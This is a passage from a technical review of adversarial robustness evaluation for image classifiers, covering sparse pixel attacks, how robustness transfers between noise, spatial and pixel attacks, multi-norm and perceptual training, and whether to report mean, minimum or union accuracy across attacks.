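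The acceptance rule mattered most. On the sTRADES network, GRS left 58.0% of images unbroken with its usual rule and 87.2% when it accepted every change. Across the ten networks in this test, accepting every change raised the unbroken share by 9 to 29 points. Removing all use of the gradient from an earlier version of GRS weakened the attack by only 1.3 to 5.9 points on CIFAR-10. Sparse PGD might not gain as much from a stricter rule, because it always accepts every change and still left only 9.4% of images unbroken on Gowal's network, where GRS left 26.1% when it accepted everything.

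The last column of the table shows that attacks with similar scores can break different images. Of the 1,000 images for XCiT, the ensemble broke 30 that GRS had missed, so adding it to GRS lowers the bound by three points. On CIFAR-10, though, a second run of GRS may do nearly as well as adding the ensemble. Two runs of the earlier version, from different random starts, came within about half a point of the last column in 12 of the 13 settings. They used 6 units instead of up to 10. The ensemble's variety clearly mattered only for Sehwag's network, where the bound was 5.1% after two runs and 3.9% with the ensemble.

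A fairer test of GRS would include a network trained to resist it, which the study lacks. Sparse PGD looked strong until Zhong and Liu trained networks against it. The comparison with Sparse-RS also slightly favours GRS, because Sparse-RS stopped at 10,000 queries, a third of the computation GRS used.

### Patches that the pixel attacks missed

Matching sparse-AutoAttack is good evidence of an attack's strength only if sparse-AutoAttack's own estimate is close to the true robust accuracy. Some of Zhong and Liu's other results show that it can be far off. When they confined changes to two 3-by-3-pixel patches, the sTRADES network's accuracy fell to 46.7%. Two such patches cover at most 18 pixels, so the network's true robust accuracy at k = 20 can't be above 46.7%. Yet sparse-AutoAttack had measured 61.7% when it could change any 20 pixels. GRS left 58.0% on what appears to be the same network,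 which is also too high, about 11 points above that limit.

The gap is much larger on a 100-class version of ImageNet. An sAT network had 61.2% accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack with a budget of 200 pixels, but 10.0% when the attack used two patches of 10 by 10 pixels, which also cover at most 200 pixels.

Zhong and Liu take the patch results as evidence that training doesn't protect against unfamiliar kinds of change. But these patches obey the same pixel budget, so the results also show that the search fell short by at least 15 points on one network and 51 on the other. This is probably because compact blocks disturb a convolutional network more than scattered pixels do, an assumption behind the design of Square Attack. A search that swaps pixels separately will rarely assemble a block. Greedy acceptance may make this even harder, because it rejects a block's first pixels if they don't help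 on their own.

Proofs could show how much error remains, but they are feasible only for small networks and small pixel budgets. Deng and colleagues split the possible sets of pixels into groups and try to prove each group safe, dividing a group further when its proof fails. With a budget of five pixels, they verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, mostly for small greyscale images. The best earlier verifier verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively.

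For now, GRS looks like a good replacement for sparse-AutoAttack when an evaluator has access to gradients, provided that a patch attack runs alongside it and its successes count towards the same k. Even a perfect sparse attack would miss other attack families, such as spatial shifts and faint noise over the whole image, which change far more than 20 pixels. Replacing the ensemble with GRS saves up to four units of computation per image, which the evaluator could use for attacks from those families.

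## Does robustness to one kind of attack carry over to the others?

AutoAttack, stAdv and Pixle change images in different ways and under different limits, so a classifier can fail against one of them for reasons unrelated to the other two.

| | AutoAttack | stAdv | Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Usually every colour value, by a little | Where each pixel takes its colour from | A few pixels, which take colours from elsewhere in the image |
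| Limit on the change | A norm budget, such as 8/255 for L-infinity | Originally none, only a penalty on uneven movement; later versions cap the displacement | None fixed in advance; up to 900 pixels in the main tests |
| Access to the model | Gradients, plus one attack that needs only scores | Gradients | Class probabilities |
| Search | Four attacks in a fixed order | L-BFGS, or a form of PGD in later versions | Random search that keeps the best patch of each round |
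| Cost per image | About 9,700 passes through the network if no attack succeeds | Often 20 gradient steps in later versions | Up to 5,000 queries; about 120 on average on an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet |
| What an error reveals | Sensitivity to faint noise | Sensitivity to the exact position of edges | Dependence on a few pixels |

The three attacks have not been tested equally thoroughly. Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 defences, while the main tests of Pixle used six undefended networks. Surviving an attack is evidence of robustness to attacks of the same kind, and this evidence is therefore stronger for AutoAttack than for the other two.

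### How little the families overlap

On CIFAR-10, moving all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 changes the image by almost the same L2 distance as turning one black pixel white:

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74, \qquad \sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2} \approx 1.73$$

But the largest change to any single value is 0.031 in the first case and 1 in the second. The next table adds a 0.3-pixel shift of a black-to-white edge running the full height of the image, and a change of 20 pixels from black to white.

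| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 1,024 |
| Edge shifted by 0.3 pixels | 0.3 | 2.94 | 28.8 | 32 |
| One pixel, black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 pixels, black to white | 1 | 7.75 | 60 | 20 |

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits only the first of these changes, and a budget of 20 pixels permits only the last two. An image satisfies both budgets if at most 20 of its pixels change, each by at most 8/255. But such a change has an L2 norm of at most 0.24, a seventh of what the L-infinity budget allows.

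A single large budget does not solve this problem. An L2 budget that allowed 20 flipped pixels would have to be 7.75, more than 15 times the usual 0.5, and would also let an attacker change every colour value by about 36/255. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) argue that adversarial training with a norm budget large enough to cover every kind of change would perform poorly.

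Robustness to one kind of attack could still carry over to the others. For example, a classifier that relied on an object's overall shape might resist noise, small shifts and bright specks. Only experiments can show whether real networks resist all three.

### Training on one family, testing on another

Laidlaw and colleagues ran AutoAttack and stAdv on the same CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows the percentage of images each network still classified correctly. The attack budgets were 8/255 for L-infinity and 1 for L2.

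| Trained on | Unaltered | AutoAttack, L-infinity | AutoAttack, L2 | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| stAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |

A good deal of robustness carries over between the two norms, but almost none carries over between noise and spatial transformations, in either direction. The L-infinity network did, however, keep 54.5% accuracy under ReColorAdv, an attack that shifts the colours of an image, compared with 65.0% for a network trained on that attack. Noise training may help there because a slight recolouring also changes many values by small amounts.

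L-infinity training also gave little robustness to pixel-sparse attacks. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, five CIFAR-10 networks with L-infinity training kept between 3.1% and 8.5% accuracy when the GRS attack could change 20 pixels. The two networks trained on sparse attacks kept 34.8% and 58.0%.

No published study appears to run AutoAttack, stAdv and Pixle on the same networks, so the three-way comparison relies on separate studies. Song and colleagues' test of Pixle on an adversarially trained transformer comes closest, but that test set no fixed pixel budget, so its result isn't directly comparable with the network's AutoAttack score.

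### The answer depends on the budget

The figures above come from fairly large spatial and pixel budgets. Noise training helps much more at smaller budgets. When sparse-AutoAttack could change five pixels, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 5.7% accuracy and Gowal and colleagues' L-infinity network kept 44.3%. At thirty pixels, that advantage had almost disappeared.

The same seems to hold for spatial attacks. Under Zhang and Wang's attack, capped at 0.3 pixels, noise training raised accuracy from 0.1% to 45.6%. The 4.8% that Laidlaw and colleagues report comes from a different version of stAdv, whose budget is hard to compare with 0.3 pixels. Still, an evaluator who tested only Zhang and Wang's budget would conclude that robustness to noise carries over to spatial attacks, while one who tested only Laidlaw and colleagues' would conclude the opposite.

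In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet to resist L-infinity, L2, L1, elastic and JPEG attacks (JPEG attacks alter the frequency pattern that JPEG compression stores). They tested the networks with 32 combinations of attack and budget. For each attack, they recommend testing a range of budgets. The smallest should leave an adversarially trained network about as accurate as it is on unaltered images, and the largest should cause many errors or produce images that start to confuse people. When they deliberately chose mismatched ranges, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results.

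Across the full range of attack budgets, training on large elastic deformations improved accuracy against them but lowered it against all four other attack types. Testing each attack at a single budget would have hidden this. Kang and colleagues were not confident that their search had found the worst elastic deformations, even with 100 steps, so the accuracies against elastic attacks may be too high. That would not explain why accuracy fell under the other attacks.

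They also found that L2 training gave slightly less protection than L-infinity training against L-infinity attacks but more against the other attacks. Later results are consistent with this. On the same ImageNet subset, Laidlaw and colleagues' L2-trained network kept 22.8% accuracy under stAdv, and their L-infinity-trained network kept 4.6%. Wang and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. Under GRS with 20 pixels, the L2-trained one kept 7.5% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained one kept 3.1%. An L2 budget lets the training attack either spread its change across the image or concentrate it in a few pixels, which probably prepares the network for more kinds of change.

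### The theoretical case for a trade-off

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another, and proved that for some data it does. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

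Each weak feature alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but their sum predicts it reliably. If d = 10,000 and α = 3, then η = 0.03, and the sum of the weak features averages +300 or −300, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum matches the label more than 99.8% of the time.

An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η can move every feature by 0.06. This shifts the sum of the weak features by 600, enough to turn +300 into −300, but barely changes the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the sum of the weak ones by only 2. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists the L-infinity attacker but not the L1 attacker, while the reverse is true of a classifier that uses the weak features.

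No cleverer combination of the features escapes this. Suppose the L-infinity attacker alters an example of class +1 by shifting all its weak features. Its strong feature still points to +1 with probability p₀, and its weak features now centre on −η. If the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of an example of class −1, the result has exactly the same distribution. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so every answer is right for one and wrong for the other. The error rates under the two attacks therefore satisfy

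$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_\infty + R_1) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A classifier that always outputs +1 does just as well. The L1 attacker in this argument changes only one feature, so the result also applies to a pixel-sparse attacker who can change a single pixel.

For rotations and shifts, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features on a grid and make the strong feature slightly noisy. The weak features are interchangeable, so the attacker gains only by moving the strong feature to one of N places. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49. A classifier that ignores all N places relies on weak features, which L-infinity noise can reverse. The average error is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

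These results concern an artificial data set with only two kinds of feature. Photographs have many more, and Tramèr and Boneh warn that results for such simple distributions don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

### How large the trade-off is in practice

They then trained CIFAR-10 networks on pairs of attack types, using either the average loss over both attacks or, for each image, the loss under the worse attack. The L-infinity budget was 4/255, half the usual one. The L1 budget was about 7.8, and the spatial attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. The table shows union robust accuracy, in percent, on 1,000 images. The last row is the highest accuracy a single network could reach if it matched each specialised network on that network's own attack.

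| Trained on | L-infinity and L1 | L-infinity and rotation-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity only | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| The other attack only | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| Both, average loss | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| Both, worse attack | 61.1 | 65.7 |
| Limit without a trade-off | 66.2 | 71.0 |

The trade-off lowers accuracy by about five points but does not reduce the network to guessing. Leaving a family of attacks out of training does far more damage, and can reduce union accuracy to zero. On these networks, robustness therefore seems to carry over poorly mostly because training omits some attacks, and only slightly because the two goals conflict.

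Both jointly trained networks classified every attacked training image correctly, so they had enough capacity to fit both attacks. They generalised poorly to new images, though more training data might help. Mixing noise with a rotation lowered the accuracy of the network trained on the worse of the two attacks from 65.7% to 56.0%.

MNIST was harder than CIFAR-10. Networks trained separately on L-infinity, L1 or L2 attacks did well against their own attack, but a network trained on all three kept only about half its accuracy. Gradient masking was part of the cause. L-infinity training had made the first layer insensitive to pixel values below the attack budget, which works because most MNIST pixels are black. An L1 or L2 attack can push a pixel past that threshold, but the gradient is zero until the pixel reaches it, so PGD never pushes the pixel that far. This probably also explains why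 Square Attack did so much better than PGD on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network.

### Training on several norms at once

Separate attacks are a clumsy way to train on several norms, because each search explores only its own permitted region. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the searches. At every step, their method tries one L-infinity move, one L2 move and one L1 move from the current perturbation δ and keeps the most harmful:

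$$\delta_p^{t+1} = \Pi_p\big(\delta^t + v_p(\delta^t)\big), \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}} L(x + \delta_p^{t+1})$$

Here v_p is the steepest step under norm p, and Π_p projects the result back into that norm's budget. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, at budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12. The last column is the percentage of images classified correctly under all the attacks.

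| Trained on | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| All three, worst attack | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three, average loss | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| All three, merged search | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The merged search reached three times the union accuracy of L-infinity training and was 2.7 points less accurate against L-infinity attacks, which again suggests that the trade-off is small.

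In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) found that training on all three norms took about four times as long as training on L-infinity alone. Their method saves time by drawing one attack at random for each batch. It also penalises the network for giving different predictions on the original image, the attacked image and a copy with noise from a second, learned network. On CIFAR-10 it reached 41.4% union accuracy after 8.4 hours of training, compared with 42.7% after 16.7 hours for the merged search. Random sampling alone gave 35.0%, the consistency penalty raised that to 40.6%, and the learned noise added the remaining 0.8 points.

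Maini and colleagues' method scored 47.0% in their own tests and 42.7% in Madaan and colleagues' tests. Madaan and colleagues used a larger network and a smaller L1 budget, both of which should have raised the score, but they also included AutoAttack, which probably accounts for much of the drop.

Training with additional unlabelled images raised the union accuracy of Madaan and colleagues' method from 41.4% to 47.2%, and its accuracy on unaltered images from 81.7% to 88.7%, though training took more than nine times as long. The improvement fits Tramèr and Boneh's evidence that generalisation is the obstacle.

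The L1 results deserve less trust than the others. After training on L1 alone, Tramèr and Boneh's network kept 66.2% accuracy under L1 attacks, Madaan and colleagues' kept 80.7%, and Maini and colleagues' kept 7.9%. Maini and colleagues' network had resisted PGD reasonably well and failed only against attacks that use no gradients. Madaan and colleagues' network may have the same problem, since it scored 0.0% under both L2 and L-infinity attacks. This matters for pixel-sparse robustness because L1 is the closest of the three norms to a pixel count. For example, an L1 budget of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white.

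None of these networks was trained on rotated or translated images. Madaan and colleagues' network kept 52.4% accuracy under a rotation-and-translation attack, about as much as the three other multi-norm networks they tested. That is surprisingly high, since Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity network kept only about 9% when they tried every combination of rotation and translation on a grid. Training on several norms may explain the gap, but Madaan and colleagues may also have used a weaker search or a smaller range of movements. When they added a spatial attack to the training, accuracy rose to 68.9%.

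### Perceptual adversarial training

Instead of listing kinds of change, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to train against every change that a person would not notice. They measured visibility with LPIPS, a distance between the internal activations of a neural network:

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

The list φ(x) contains the normalised activations of every layer for image x. To test whether the distance between these lists matches human vision, participants viewed pairs of images for a second each and judged whether the two were the same. Across seven types of attack, the share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the distance computed with AlexNet.

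Perceptual adversarial training searches for harmful images within a limit on this distance. It can compute the distance with the network being trained or with a separate AlexNet. The table compares both versions to training on all four test attacks at once, again as percentages on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | stAdv | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, average loss | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 |
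| All four, worst attack | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

Perceptual training used none of the four attacks, yet it matched or beat training directly on their union and took about a quarter of the time. On the ImageNet subset, it reached 32.5% accuracy against a union of five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training. This broader robustness came with weaker robustness to L-infinity attacks. In the same study, the L-infinity network kept 49.0% accuracy under those attacks, almost 20 points more than either perceptual network.

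Laidlaw and colleagues describe this as robustness to unforeseen attacks. The attacks were unforeseen in that training never used them, but Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that noise and small movements lie almost entirely within the set of invisible changes, so training did cover these indirectly. Visible changes such as patches lie outside that set. A few bright specks on a clean photograph can be visible too, and the tests included no pixel-sparse attack, so the results are little evidence of robustness to Pixle or GRS. The networks were also vulnerable to changes inside the set. The strongest perceptual attack left 9.8% accuracy on the best CIFAR-10 network and 2.4% on the best ImageNet one.

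### Attacks kept out of training

A stricter test withholds some attacks from the people who design the defence. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues proposed six attacks for this purpose: L1, elastic, JPEG, and three that add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. In the snow attack, the attacker controls details such as the direction and brightness of the snowflakes.

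They test each attack A at six budgets and compare the network M with the best accuracy that training directly on that attack achieved:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

ATA is that best accuracy. A network that averages 30% where a specialised one averages 60% scores 50. The table shows how networks trained against L-infinity attacks scored on those attacks and, on average, on the six unforeseen ones. Training budgets are on the 0–255 scale.

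| L-infinity training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | L-infinity score | Mean unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training against noise tripled the network's score on attacks it was not trained on, so some robustness carries over. Raising the training budget beyond about 8 mostly improved the L-infinity score while lowering the others. A researcher who tuned a defence on L-infinity accuracy alone would choose a budget of 16 and get a network that does worse against the unforeseen attacks than one trained at 4. The best mean score, 50.7, came from L2 training.

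### Recent methods

The union figures from 2019 and 2020 are historical results rather than current limits. Training against single norms has since improved a great deal with larger networks and data sets, which have probably helped joint training too. But progress on the worst case was slow for some time. In 2023, all 16 defences in Dai and colleagues' *MultiRobustBench* did worse than random guessing against the worst of its nine attack types.

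More recent CIFAR-10 scores are high against individual kinds of attack: 73.71% under L-infinity attacks, 63.0% when the attack can change 20 pixels, and 61.5% under stAdv's spatial transformations. But these scores come from three different networks, so they don't show that one network can resist all three kinds of attack.

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network trained without adversarial examples. The network is built from coupled oscillators, whose states influence one another as it processes an image. The researchers tested it with the randomised version of AutoAttack, PGD, Square Attack, examples made on another network, and random noise. All five change pixel values, either within a norm limit or at random, but none moves pixels or makes large changes to only a few of them.

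The 76.63% score should be treated with the same caution as other scores from randomised AutoAttack. But if the robustness is real, this network is an especially good candidate for spatial and sparse tests. An adversarially trained network may be robust mainly to the noise it was trained on. This network wasn't trained on any such noise, so high accuracy under stAdv and GRS would suggest that its architecture resists small changes in general. Low accuracy would suggest that robustness can be specific to noise even when it doesn't come from adversarial training.

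## What does an average over attacks tell you?

A network tested with AutoAttack, a spatial attack and a sparse attack gets three scores, but readers usually want one. The obvious choice is the average over attacks, which has a precise meaning, though readers seldom interpret it that way.

Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues that labels 93.52% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy, 0.00% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss, 0.00% under FAB and 35.82% under Square Attack. The mean of the four scores is 31.3%, but targeted APGD alone found an adversarial example for every image, so union robust accuracy is 0%.

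The 31.3% is the accuracy to expect against an attacker who picks one of the four attacks at random for each image. Half the time this attacker picks targeted APGD or FAB and always succeeds. A quarter of the time the attacker picks cross-entropy APGD and nearly always fails. If c_a(x_i) is again 1 when image i survives attack a and 0 when it doesn't, then for m attacks and N images,

$$\text{mean over attacks} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_a(x_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a} c_a(x_i)\Big]$$

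The bracket on the right is the share of attacks that image i survives. An image that survives three out of four attacks therefore counts as 0.75 in the mean but 0 in the union.

Pang and colleagues' network shouldn't get partial credit for withstanding cross-entropy APGD. All four attacks search the same set of permitted images, so the 89.48% accuracy measures how badly that attack searches on this network. Adding a near-copy of the attack, with the same score, would raise the mean to 43.0% without changing the network.

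### The attacker behind each number

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, criticised papers that list a defence's error rates under many attacks and let the reader conclude that the defence mostly works. An invented table in the paper shows error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. This defence has failed, because a real attacker would choose the third attack, yet it looks good in two of the three columns and its mean accuracy is 62%.

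Reporting only the lowest accuracy is better than averaging, but it can still greatly overstate robustness. In Goodfellow's extreme case, each attack breaks exactly one image, a different one each time. With 1,000 images and 1,000 such attacks, the mean and minimum accuracy are both 99.9%, but accuracy against the union of the attacks is 0%.

Each of the three numbers describes a different attacker:

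- The union describes one who can try every attack on an image and use whichever works.
- The minimum describes one who must use the same attack on every image but knows which attack is best.
- The mean describes one who draws an attack at random.

The union is never higher than the minimum, and the minimum is never higher than the mean.

Some real attackers can't try every attack. Goodfellow mentions attackers whose accounts would be banned for suspicious experiments, and attackers who have little time and don't know in advance which image they will have to alter. The union overstates the risk from them. But the mean is also the wrong measure, since an attacker with one attempt would still prefer the best attack to a random one. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also try all the attacks in private and submit only the one that works.

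### Two invented models

Suppose an evaluator tests two models with AutoAttack, stAdv and Pixle, each at a fixed budget, and records the percentage of images each model still classifies correctly under each attack.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 50 | 35 |
| stAdv | 30 | 30 |
| Pixle | 10 | 20 |
| Mean | 30.0 | 28.3 |
| Minimum | 10 | 20 |
| Union | 0 to 10 | 0 to 20 |

Model A has a higher mean than model B but a lower minimum. An attacker who always uses Pixle succeeds on 90% of images against A and 80% against B.

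The order of the means also depends on which attacks the evaluator happened to include. Suppose the evaluator adds a long run of PGD that gives the same scores as AutoAttack. The means become 35% and 30%, so A's lead grows from 1.7 points to 5. If the evaluator instead adds a second pixel attack that duplicates Pixle, the means become 25% and 26.25%, and B takes the lead. In general, if w₁ is the weight on AutoAttack and w₃ the weight on Pixle, A leads by

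$$15\,w_1 - 10\,w_3$$

points, so A has the higher mean whenever AutoAttack has more than two thirds of Pixle's weight. Duplicates don't affect the minimum or the union, because breaking the same images twice proves nothing new.

The minimum doesn't determine which model is more robust to all three attacks together. Of 100 test images, model A still classifies ten correctly under Pixle. A's union is 10% if AutoAttack and stAdv also fail on those ten, and 0% if AutoAttack breaks them all. Model B's union can likewise be anywhere from 0% to 20%. If A's is 9% and B's is 3%, A is more robust to an attacker who can choose among the three, despite its lower minimum.

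For scores r_a, written as fractions, the most that anyone can deduce is

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_a (1-r_a)\Big) \;\le\; \text{union} \;\le\; \min_a r_a$$

The lower limit assumes that no two attacks break the same image, so three scores of 90% give a union of at least 70%. But with three attacks, the lower limit is zero unless the mean is above 66.7%, and few networks are that robust to attacks from several families. The evaluator therefore needs a record of which images each attack broke to calculate the union.

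Multiplying the scores is no substitute for that record, because real attacks tend to fail on the same easy images. A's union accuracy would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.5%, if surviving one attack were unrelated to surviving another. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of four attacks for each image. Its four scores multiply to 2.0%, but its union accuracy was 21.4%.

### Real rankings that change

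The reversal between A and B also happens with real networks. The next table gives the mean and minimum accuracy alongside the union accuracy for five of Laidlaw and colleagues' networks. The four attacks are L-infinity AutoAttack, L2 AutoAttack, stAdv and recolouring.

| Trained on | Mean | Minimum | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 31.9 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| L2 | 37.2 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| All four, average loss | 41.2 | 20.3 | 14.7 |
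| All four, worst attack | 40.0 | 25.7 | 21.4 |
| Perceptual attacks, AlexNet distance | 48.5 | 28.7 | 27.8 |

The network trained on the average loss has slightly higher mean accuracy than the one trained on the worst attack, but its union accuracy is almost seven points lower. This difference follows from their training objectives. *RAMP* explains that training on the average tends to preserve accuracy on unaltered images but doesn't penalise a network for failing badly under one attack.

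The small lead in the mean for the network trained on the average loss depends on counting noise twice, once for each norm. Without the L2 attack, its mean is 41.7%, compared with 43.2% for the network trained on the worst attack. Leaving out the L-infinity attack instead also reverses the order.

The table also shows that the minimum is a poor predictor of the union. The union is 97% of the minimum for the perceptually trained network but about a fifth of the minimum for the L-infinity network.

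Means are even harder to compare when they cover different attacks for each network. Laidlaw and colleagues report an "unseen mean", which leaves out the attacks a network trained on, and say that perceptual training nearly doubled it. Their figures are 25.3% for the L2 network and 48.5% for the best perceptual one. The arithmetic shows that the L2 network's mean includes a perceptual attack on which its accuracy was 0.3%, while the perceptual network's mean leaves that attack out. On the three attacks that neither network trained on, the means are 33.6% and 53.6%. Perceptual training still did much better, but it raised the mean by about 60% rather than nearly doubling it.

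In Croce and Hein's evaluation, averaging over the four attacks would have reversed the order of two networks tested under the same threat model. Zhang and Xu's network would have ranked sixth of 25 instead of seventeenth, and finished seven points above the network from Mądry and colleagues instead of seven below it.

### The DeepSec critique

The best-known dispute about averages concerns DeepSec, a platform for comparing 16 attacks and 13 defences on the same images. Ling and colleagues published a large comparison with it in 2019. Carlini (2019) objected in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* that the comparison judged each defence by its average accuracy over the attacks instead of its accuracy under the most effective one. A defence called NAT had the highest average on CIFAR-10, but according to Carlini, earlier attacks had already shown that it was less accurate than Mądry and colleagues'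 adversarial training under every distance measure.

Carlini also explained that a DeepSec score of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time when they pick a threat model at random and then pick a random attack designed for it. The threat model would be L-infinity 50% of the time, L2 45% and L0 5%. No attacker would behave like this, so Carlini calls the average "completely uninformative".

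The percentages are close to the shares for eight, seven and one attacks out of 16, so they probably reflect how many attacks of each kind the platform included, not a judgement about which kinds matter. If so, a defence that failed completely against the only L0 attack would lose at most about six percentage points from its average.

A minimum calculated from DeepSec's numbers would also have been unreliable, because many of the numbers were wrong. DeepSec generated its adversarial examples on undefended networks and replayed them on the defended ones, so no attack used the defended network's gradients. On MNIST, its version of FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's version succeeded on 66% against the same network. Across 16 runs of DeepSec's code, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, but the paper reported no error bars. One MNIST attack even succeeded less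 often with an L-infinity budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, a clear sign that the attack's search had failed.

Another of Carlini's objections applies to any table that compares success rates across attacks. DeepSec replayed only the examples that had fooled the undefended network, so each attack's rate covered a different set of images, and averaging the rates mixes those sets. Against one adversarially trained network, a one-step attack called LLC succeeded on 39% of 134 images, while its stronger iterative version, ILLC, succeeded on 16.3% of 1,000. ILLC therefore fooled the network on about 163 images and LLC on only about 52, even though LLC had the higher success rate.

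*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a new evaluation platform that aims to avoid DeepSec's flaws, including its use of averages. It presents the results as two kinds of robustness curve instead.

### Tests outside the declared threat model

Carlini also objected that it was unfair for DeepSec to test defences against attacks they were never claimed to resist. For example, Mądry and colleagues designed their CIFAR-10 defence for L-infinity changes of less than 0.031, but DeepSec also tested it against L0 and L1 attacks.

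The same objection could apply to testing an L-infinity defence with stAdv or Pixle, but such a test is legitimate as long as researchers state explicitly that it uses a different threat model, as the critique itself recommends. The guidelines by Carlini and colleagues even recommend testing any defence that its inventors present as general against rotations, translations, common image corruptions and random noise.

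An average doesn't show how a network does against each attack. A reader who sees only the 31.9% mean for Laidlaw and colleagues' L-infinity network can't tell whether it does worse than claimed against L-infinity attacks or does well against those and fails against others.

### MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues built MultiRobustBench partly to replace plain averages with a fairer measure. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks per model. The types are L1, L2, L-infinity, stAdv, elastic, recolouring, two JPEG attacks and a perceptual attack.

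They object to both the plain mean and the plain union because attacks differ in difficulty. If even the best available model can only reach 10% accuracy under one attack, every model's union will be 10% or less, however well it does otherwise. Their competitiveness ratio (CR) therefore works much like Kang and colleagues' score for unforeseen attacks, but it divides by the best achievable accuracy, acc*(P), separately for each attack P:

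$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{P \in K} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}, \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{P \in K} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

K contains the 180 attacks and one entry for unaltered images, all weighted equally. Nobody knows the true best accuracy, so Dai and colleagues estimate it by training three small networks (ResNet-18s) directly on each type of attack and averaging their scores. Because these networks are small, a large model can score above 100 on an attack.

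Using the ratio can change which of the invented models ranks first. Suppose networks trained for the purpose reach 75% under AutoAttack, 60% under stAdv and 40% under Pixle. Model A's ratios are then 66.7%, 50% and 25%, with a mean of 47.2%. Model B's are 46.7%, 50% and 50%, with a mean of 48.9%. B now leads because its ten extra points under Pixle count for more when the best accuracy is only 40%. This also makes the ratio sensitive to small differences at large budgets. If the best accuracy is 10%, a one-point difference in accuracy, which could be noise, changes the ratio by ten points.

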